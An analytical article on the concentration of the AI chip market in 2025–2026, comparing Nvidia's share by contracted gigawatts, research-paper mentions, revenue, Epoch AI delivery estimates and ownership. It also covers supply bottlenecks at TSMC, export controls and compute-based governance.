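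Air Street Press cautions that most of this capacity is "still a contract rather than a cluster" and that OpenAI's Broadcom chip is at an especially early stage. It adds that its non-Nvidia total for Anthropic is probably too low, because Anthropic has disclosed only some of its Trainium and TPU commitments in gigawatts. Air Street also calls Nvidia OpenAI's largest single supplier, although it lists the same 10 gigawatts for Broadcom.

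The total for OpenAI leaves out the 2 gigawatts of Trainium and the 750 megawatts from Cerebras, and adding them reduces Nvidia's share from 38% to 35%. It also leaves out about 4.5 gigawatts of data centers that Oracle is providing, the first of which uses Nvidia GPUs. If all of that capacity ran on Nvidia chips and came on top of the 10 gigawatts, Nvidia's share would be 44%. But the two agreements may overlap, since chips ordered under one could go into buildings leased under the other. The mid-2026 total for Anthropic leaves out its 2-gigawatt agreement with AMD, which came later.

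Orders for Nvidia's chips can also fail to result in installations. In July 2026, Air Street counted about 100,000 installed GPUs from Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell line, which includes the GB200, and nearly 2 million more that buyers were installing or had announced. Only 5% of the total was in operation.

Nvidia's GPUs were arriving quickly, though. By the October update, the State of AI Report counted 550,000 of these GPUs at a single site, Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. That number comes from a post by Musk and deserves some caution. But a June share prospectus had already listed 220,000 online there, so the July count was probably too low. Oracle also delivered at least 131,000 GPUs to OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, between June and August. At that time, AMD was only starting up its first Helios racks.

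### Little change in research papers

In the 2026 Compute Index, Nvidia's chips account for about 91% of the mentions of accelerators in AI papers. Air Street Press projects 44,715 mentions of Nvidia out of 49,339 for 2026, based on papers published by 1 June. Both numbers are about 11% higher than in 2025, so Nvidia's share has hardly changed.

The June 2025 projection put Nvidia's 2025 figure just under 90%. The growth rates in the 2026 edition of the index imply a final figure of about 90.5%, so a prediction that Nvidia would stay above 90% that year would have been narrowly right.

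Mentions of AMD chips rose from 251 to 472, and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213. Both still trail Apple, at 998, probably because many researchers run small models on their own Macs. Groq (264) and Cerebras (242) have the most mentions among the startups. TPU mentions fell by 7%, even though Google was selling gigawatts of TPU capacity that year.

The difference between 91% of mentions and about a third of contracted gigawatts makes sense given who has the resources to leave CUDA. The contracts come from two companies that each use a huge amount of computing, while the papers come from thousands of groups with modest needs. The papers also lag behind purchases. Mentions of Nvidia's H100 and H200 doubled in 2026, although newer chips were already replacing them in new data centers, and Blackwell chips had only 902 mentions.

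### Nvidia's revenue after the verdict

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. Data center revenue also more than doubled. AMD's closest corresponding quarter ended about a month before Nvidia's.

| Data center revenue | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | 110% | $56.4 billion |
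| AMD | $4.3 billion | $8.5 billion | 97% | $4.2 billion |

AMD nearly doubled its sales, but its data center revenue fell from 8.4% of Nvidia's to 7.9%, even though that segment includes AMD's fast-growing server processors.

Nvidia's share of the three companies' combined revenue, the measure used earlier, isn't yet available for this period because Broadcom usually reports its autumn quarter in mid-December. The share was 82.6% in autumn 2025. It will have fallen only if Broadcom's AI revenue rose from $6.5 billion to more than $14.2 billion. A fall of five percentage points would require about $22.6 billion, three and a half times as much as a year earlier. Given Broadcom's orders for TPUs, the lower figure seems achievable.

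Nvidia's own results show one sign of competition from custom chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the data center total into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other buyers, mainly smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses. Sales to the other buyers grew 195%, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew about 71%. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue therefore fell from about 69% to 56% in a year, as one would expect if Google, Amazon and Microsoft were meeting more of their needs with their own chips.

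It could also mean only that the other buyers had more room to grow. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in August that a huge market of customers had no interest in custom chips. That market includes governments. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts Nvidia's revenue from national AI programs at more than $30 billion in its 2026 financial year. The split is also less clean than it looks. Microsoft and Meta rent large numbers of Nvidia GPUs from the smaller cloud companies, so some of the $47.5 billion pays for chips that hyperscalers will use.

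Competition had not visibly hurt Nvidia's prices by October. Its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the year. It forecast 71% to 72% for the next quarter, which may reflect the cost of introducing its new Vera Rubin systems or more expensive components. Nvidia had raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion. AMD's managers said in November that demand exceeded their supply and that they were trying to get more wafers, memory and packaging. Nvidia's commitments may make that harder.

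The companies' forecasts suggest that AMD could start to grow faster than Nvidia. AMD expects its revenue to rise by more than 80% in 2027, while Nvidia expects growth of about 75% for a financial year that covers nearly the same months, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Growth of 80% would bring AMD's 2027 revenue to about $94 billion, which is less than Nvidia took in during the three months to October 2026.

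Nvidia's $130 billion forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data center accelerators or related systems in China. Huawei has gained from Nvidia's absence there. Koh reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia.

### Customers and Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Investors bet that rivals would benefit, and over four trading days that week AMD's shares rose by 30% and Broadcom's by 24%, while Nvidia's fell by 11%. The rivals' gains partly reflected a recovery from an earlier fall in technology stocks.

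Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expected buyers to become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source", according to Ortutay and Huamani's *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance* (2026). In *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, The Information also expected the resignation to speed up a change that had already begun, citing Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centers and one of AMD's Helios customers.

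These were expectations rather than canceled orders, and at least one customer, the Singaporean telecom company Singtel, said the resignation had not affected its chip supply. Nvidia published its $130 billion forecast five days after Huang left. Large buyers had already been signing with other suppliers for a year, for cost and supply reasons unrelated to who ran Nvidia.

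## How concentrated AI hardware is, by different measures

Published figures for Nvidia's share of AI hardware run from about 60% to 95%. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counted 108 companies that offer AI processors and attributed 95% of the hardware market to one of them, clearly Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026. Both figures could be right, because sales figures can leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, which measures of computing power usually include.

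### One quarter, five answers

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, contains estimates of the number, price and computing power of the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei deliver. The table applies several definitions of market share to the chips delivered in the third quarter of 2025, the last full quarter of the forecast year. Amazon's Trainium2 numbers are scaled down to match a later correction.

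| What counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, all five makers | 42% |
| Computing power, all five makers | 64% |
| Money spent, all five makers | 79% |
| Money spent, only makers that sell their chips to others (Nvidia, AMD, Huawei) | 87% |
| Money spent, only Nvidia and AMD | 95% |

Nvidia's share is smallest when measured by number of chips, because its chips are larger and more powerful than most of the others. Its share of spending is higher than its share of computing power because its customers pay more for the same peak performance. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 GPU cost about $17,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, while Google paid its suppliers about $4,400 for the same amount from its TPU v6e. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, which Google avoids.

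The last two rows leave out TPUs and Trainium, which customers in 2025 could rent but not buy. These rows apply to companies that want to own their accelerators. For those that cannot or will not buy from Huawei, AMD was the only large supplier besides Nvidia. The 95% in the last row matches Peddie's figure, but Peddie doesn't explain his method and may have used a different one.

### Inference and cloud locations

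Measuring shares of the inference market would be useful because rivals such as Groq and Cerebras have concentrated on inference. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training deeper into inference. But the same GPU can do both, and companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips between the two. OpenAI is a partial exception. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites reported figures that suggest OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between inference and research, including training. Calculating inference shares for the whole market would require a similar breakdown for every large owner, so any precise percentage involves a lot of guesswork.

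It also needs a unit suited to inference, which often depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed a new index that takes all three into account. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary computing power grew 2.6 times. A chip's arithmetic speed can therefore greatly understate its usefulness for inference.

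Another measure counts the cloud locations where customers can rent each kind of chip. It measures availability, so a data center with a few hundred Nvidia GPUs counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, and Google's own use of TPUs doesn't count. Nvidia does well on this measure because all the big clouds rent out its GPUs, whereas Amazon offers Trainium only in its own cloud. The count may reflect a small customer's choices fairly well, but it is a poor guide to who supplies the world's computing power.

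### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Most chipmakers do not publish the number of accelerators they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* describes a model that starts from reported revenue, divides it among products using the companies' comments to investors, and then divides by an estimated price for each chip. For TPUs, the starting point is what Broadcom has told investors about its AI business, along with press reports. The last step converts every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s:

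H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the maximum number of 8-bit operations per second in a chip's specifications. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. Each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

The conversion to H100 equivalents is crude. Epoch AI warns that chips differ in memory and software stability, and considers the conversion most accurate for training. An Nvidia H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, although Chinese customers paid around $12,000 per H20. The totals also exclude Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

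Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for most chips, and the top of the range is typically about twice the bottom. It is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, which Nvidia's shipment disclosures support, and least confident in its Trainium estimates. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, mainly because it now thought Google had switched to newer chips sooner than it had previously assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using volumes that Amazon had disclosed, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records.

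These revisions are larger than most year-to-year changes in market share, so the data are reliable enough to establish that Nvidia has well over half of the total, but not that it lost two percentage points.

### Shares at the end of 2025

Adding up the quarterly estimates since 2022 gives the computing power each maker had delivered by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's January table covers only part of the last quarter, so the figures for that quarter come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that uses the same unit and appears to draw on the same database.

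| Chip designer | Delivered by end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of total | Share of new deliveries, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 66.5% | 65.6% |
| Google | 3.8 | 18.4% | 21.6% |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3.5% | 2.9% |

The decimals make the arithmetic below easier to follow, but the figures are not that precise. The totals count delivered chips, some of which may not be in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that installation can take weeks or months after delivery, and the totals still include chips that owners have retired.

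In the same data, Nvidia starts with 100% of the total in early 2022. Its share has fallen since then partly because the data includes other companies' chips only from later dates. Google's TPUs enter in late 2022, when Google was already using the fourth generation, and chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter in 2024. Nvidia's cumulative share fell from 87% at the end of 2023 to about 79% three months later. It would have fallen only to about 86% if the data had still covered just Nvidia and Google.

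A cumulative share also changes slowly, because it includes everything sold in earlier years. If buyers had taken 5 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2026 and Nvidia had supplied only half of them, it would have been a serious loss of business, but Nvidia's cumulative share would have fallen only from 66.5% to about 63%.

New deliveries are therefore a better test of prediction 6. Nvidia supplied about 63% of new computing power in the third quarter of 2024, just before the prediction, and 64% a year later, which is no change given the uncertainty. Google's share rose from 14% to 21%, while AMD's fell from 13% to 5%, so Google's gain seems to have come from other challengers. The prediction holds up on this measure too, even though deliveries include the custom chips that revenue figures tend to understate.

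There is less evidence for 2026. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. That is about 2.5 times what Google received a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the whole market has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so Google's share of new deliveries may still have been close to a fifth. The comparison may favor Google, because its suppliers were moving to a more powerful TPU while Nvidia was between generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

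### A concentration index

Economists often summarize concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every company in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. For the cumulative shares above, the calculation is:

66.5² + 18.4² + 6.1² + 5.5² + 3.5² ≈ 4,840

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. AI hardware is about as concentrated as a market with two equal suppliers, which would score 5,000. Small errors in the shares make little difference to the index. With Nvidia at 65% and Google at 18%, it would be between about 4,650 and 4,840, however AMD, Amazon and Huawei divided the other 17%.

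The choice of market matters far more. A competition authority would first ask which products customers see as substitutes, and it might leave out chips that Google and Amazon design but don't sell. Counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei in the last quarter of 2025 raises the index to about 8,000.

The index measures how a market is divided, not how large it is. Suppose that Google took ten percentage points of new deliveries from Nvidia during a year in which the market grew 2.5 times. The index for new deliveries would fall from about 4,820 to 4,150, and Nvidia's share from 65.6% to 55.6%, but Nvidia would still deliver more than twice as much computing power as the year before. Most people would say that Nvidia's position has strengthened in recent years, even though its cumulative share fell from about 79% in early 2024 to 66.5% at the end of 2025, partly because of the gaps in the data.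 Its data center revenue grew from $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024 to $131.4 billion in just the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world's total, mostly from TPUs.

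Custom chips therefore have opposite effects on the two layers. Every TPU that Google installed in 2025 reduced Nvidia's share of computing power and increased the share that hyperscalers owned. Nvidia sells to a wider range of customers. In the quarter to January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% of its data center revenue to its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. This is well below the 69% that Nvidia's November 2026 breakdown implies for the previous quarter, so the categories probably differ and the two figures shouldn't be read as a trend.

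Ownership is still less concentrated than chip design. An article on longform.social gives estimates from the same research for the other four hyperscalers: just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. With Google's 5 million and a world total of about 20 million, the index is roughly 1,250 to 1,400, below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The exact figure depends on how many smaller companies own the rest.

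The companies that own AI hardware are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 30% of all the computing power delivered by then. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, other AI products and the work of other cloud customers, or was waiting to be installed.

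### Shared factories

Rival chip designers mostly depend on the same manufacturers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Micron are two of the few suppliers. TSMC then joins the processor and memory using a process called CoWoS, which virtually all high-end accelerators require.

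Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on how many accelerators anyone could make. Phone and computer companies, which used most of the advanced processor capacity, could in principle have given some of it up, but there was almost no spare packaging or memory to make more accelerators with it.

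Nvidia's large supply commitments can therefore hold AMD back. The constraint is easing, as industry estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* show TSMC's packaging capacity rising from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of spending on accelerator components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

| Layer | Largest company | Concentration index |
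|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 |
| Designing accelerators | Nvidia, 66.5% | about 4,840 |
| Owning accelerators | Google, about 25% | about 1,250 to 1,400 |

A lab that moves half its work from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs becomes less exposed to Nvidia's prices and product delays, but it gains almost no protection against an earthquake or a war in Taiwan.

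### Export controls

US export controls can work in large part because AI hardware is concentrated. Nvidia and AMD are both American, so the 2025 restrictions applied to both. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time.

Smuggling weakens the controls but probably does not defeat them. The same article cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. One hundred thousand H100s would be about a tenth of what Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which the 5% figure excludes.

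Because so few companies supply the chips, a policy change can have a very large effect. Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China if the US government approved the sales, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so those chips alone would have increased Chinese companies' computing power by about two thirds.

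The controls have also helped make Huawei a supplier that Washington cannot control. In 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China, at least on paper. It is still far behind in scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. But as Huawei becomes more capable, the US gains less from the concentration of supply among its own companies and allies.

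### Oversight and private power

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that governments can detect and count advanced chips and deny them to particular users, which is much harder with data or algorithms, and that the small number of suppliers makes this easier. Governments could then learn who is building powerful models, direct computing power toward useful projects, or enforce rules.

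The ownership figures support part of this argument. A reporting rule for five hyperscalers would cover 71% of computing power, and it would reach OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies that rent to them. A rule for chip sales alone would miss Google's own use of TPUs. Neither rule would show what the chips are used for. The leading labs use only about 30% of computing power, so a regulator would also need information about customers and workloads.

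In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that training compute is an unreliable guide to a model's risks, because better algorithms and extra computing during inference can make smaller models more capable. This is a good objection to rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. It is weaker against export controls or reporting by cloud companies, because more inference also requires more chips.

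Sastry and colleagues warned that control over computing power could threaten privacy and concentrate power. The danger of concentrated power already exists without new regulation. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and Google DeepMind competes with it. A lab in that position depends on its competitor's decisions about price and who gets scarce chips first. A government that relies on the same few companies for information and enforcement may also find it hard to act against them.

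Whether governments must choose between competition and oversight depends on which layer of the supply chain becomes less concentrated. More competition among chip designers would reduce Nvidia's pricing power without making exports much harder to control, as long as the new designs came from US companies and TSMC made them. Wider ownership of the chips would give labs more choice of supplier, but regulators would have more companies to monitor. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both want to own more of their hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Such purchases would reduce the hyperscalers' share of the hardware, but production would still depend on TSMC's factories and the same scarce memory.
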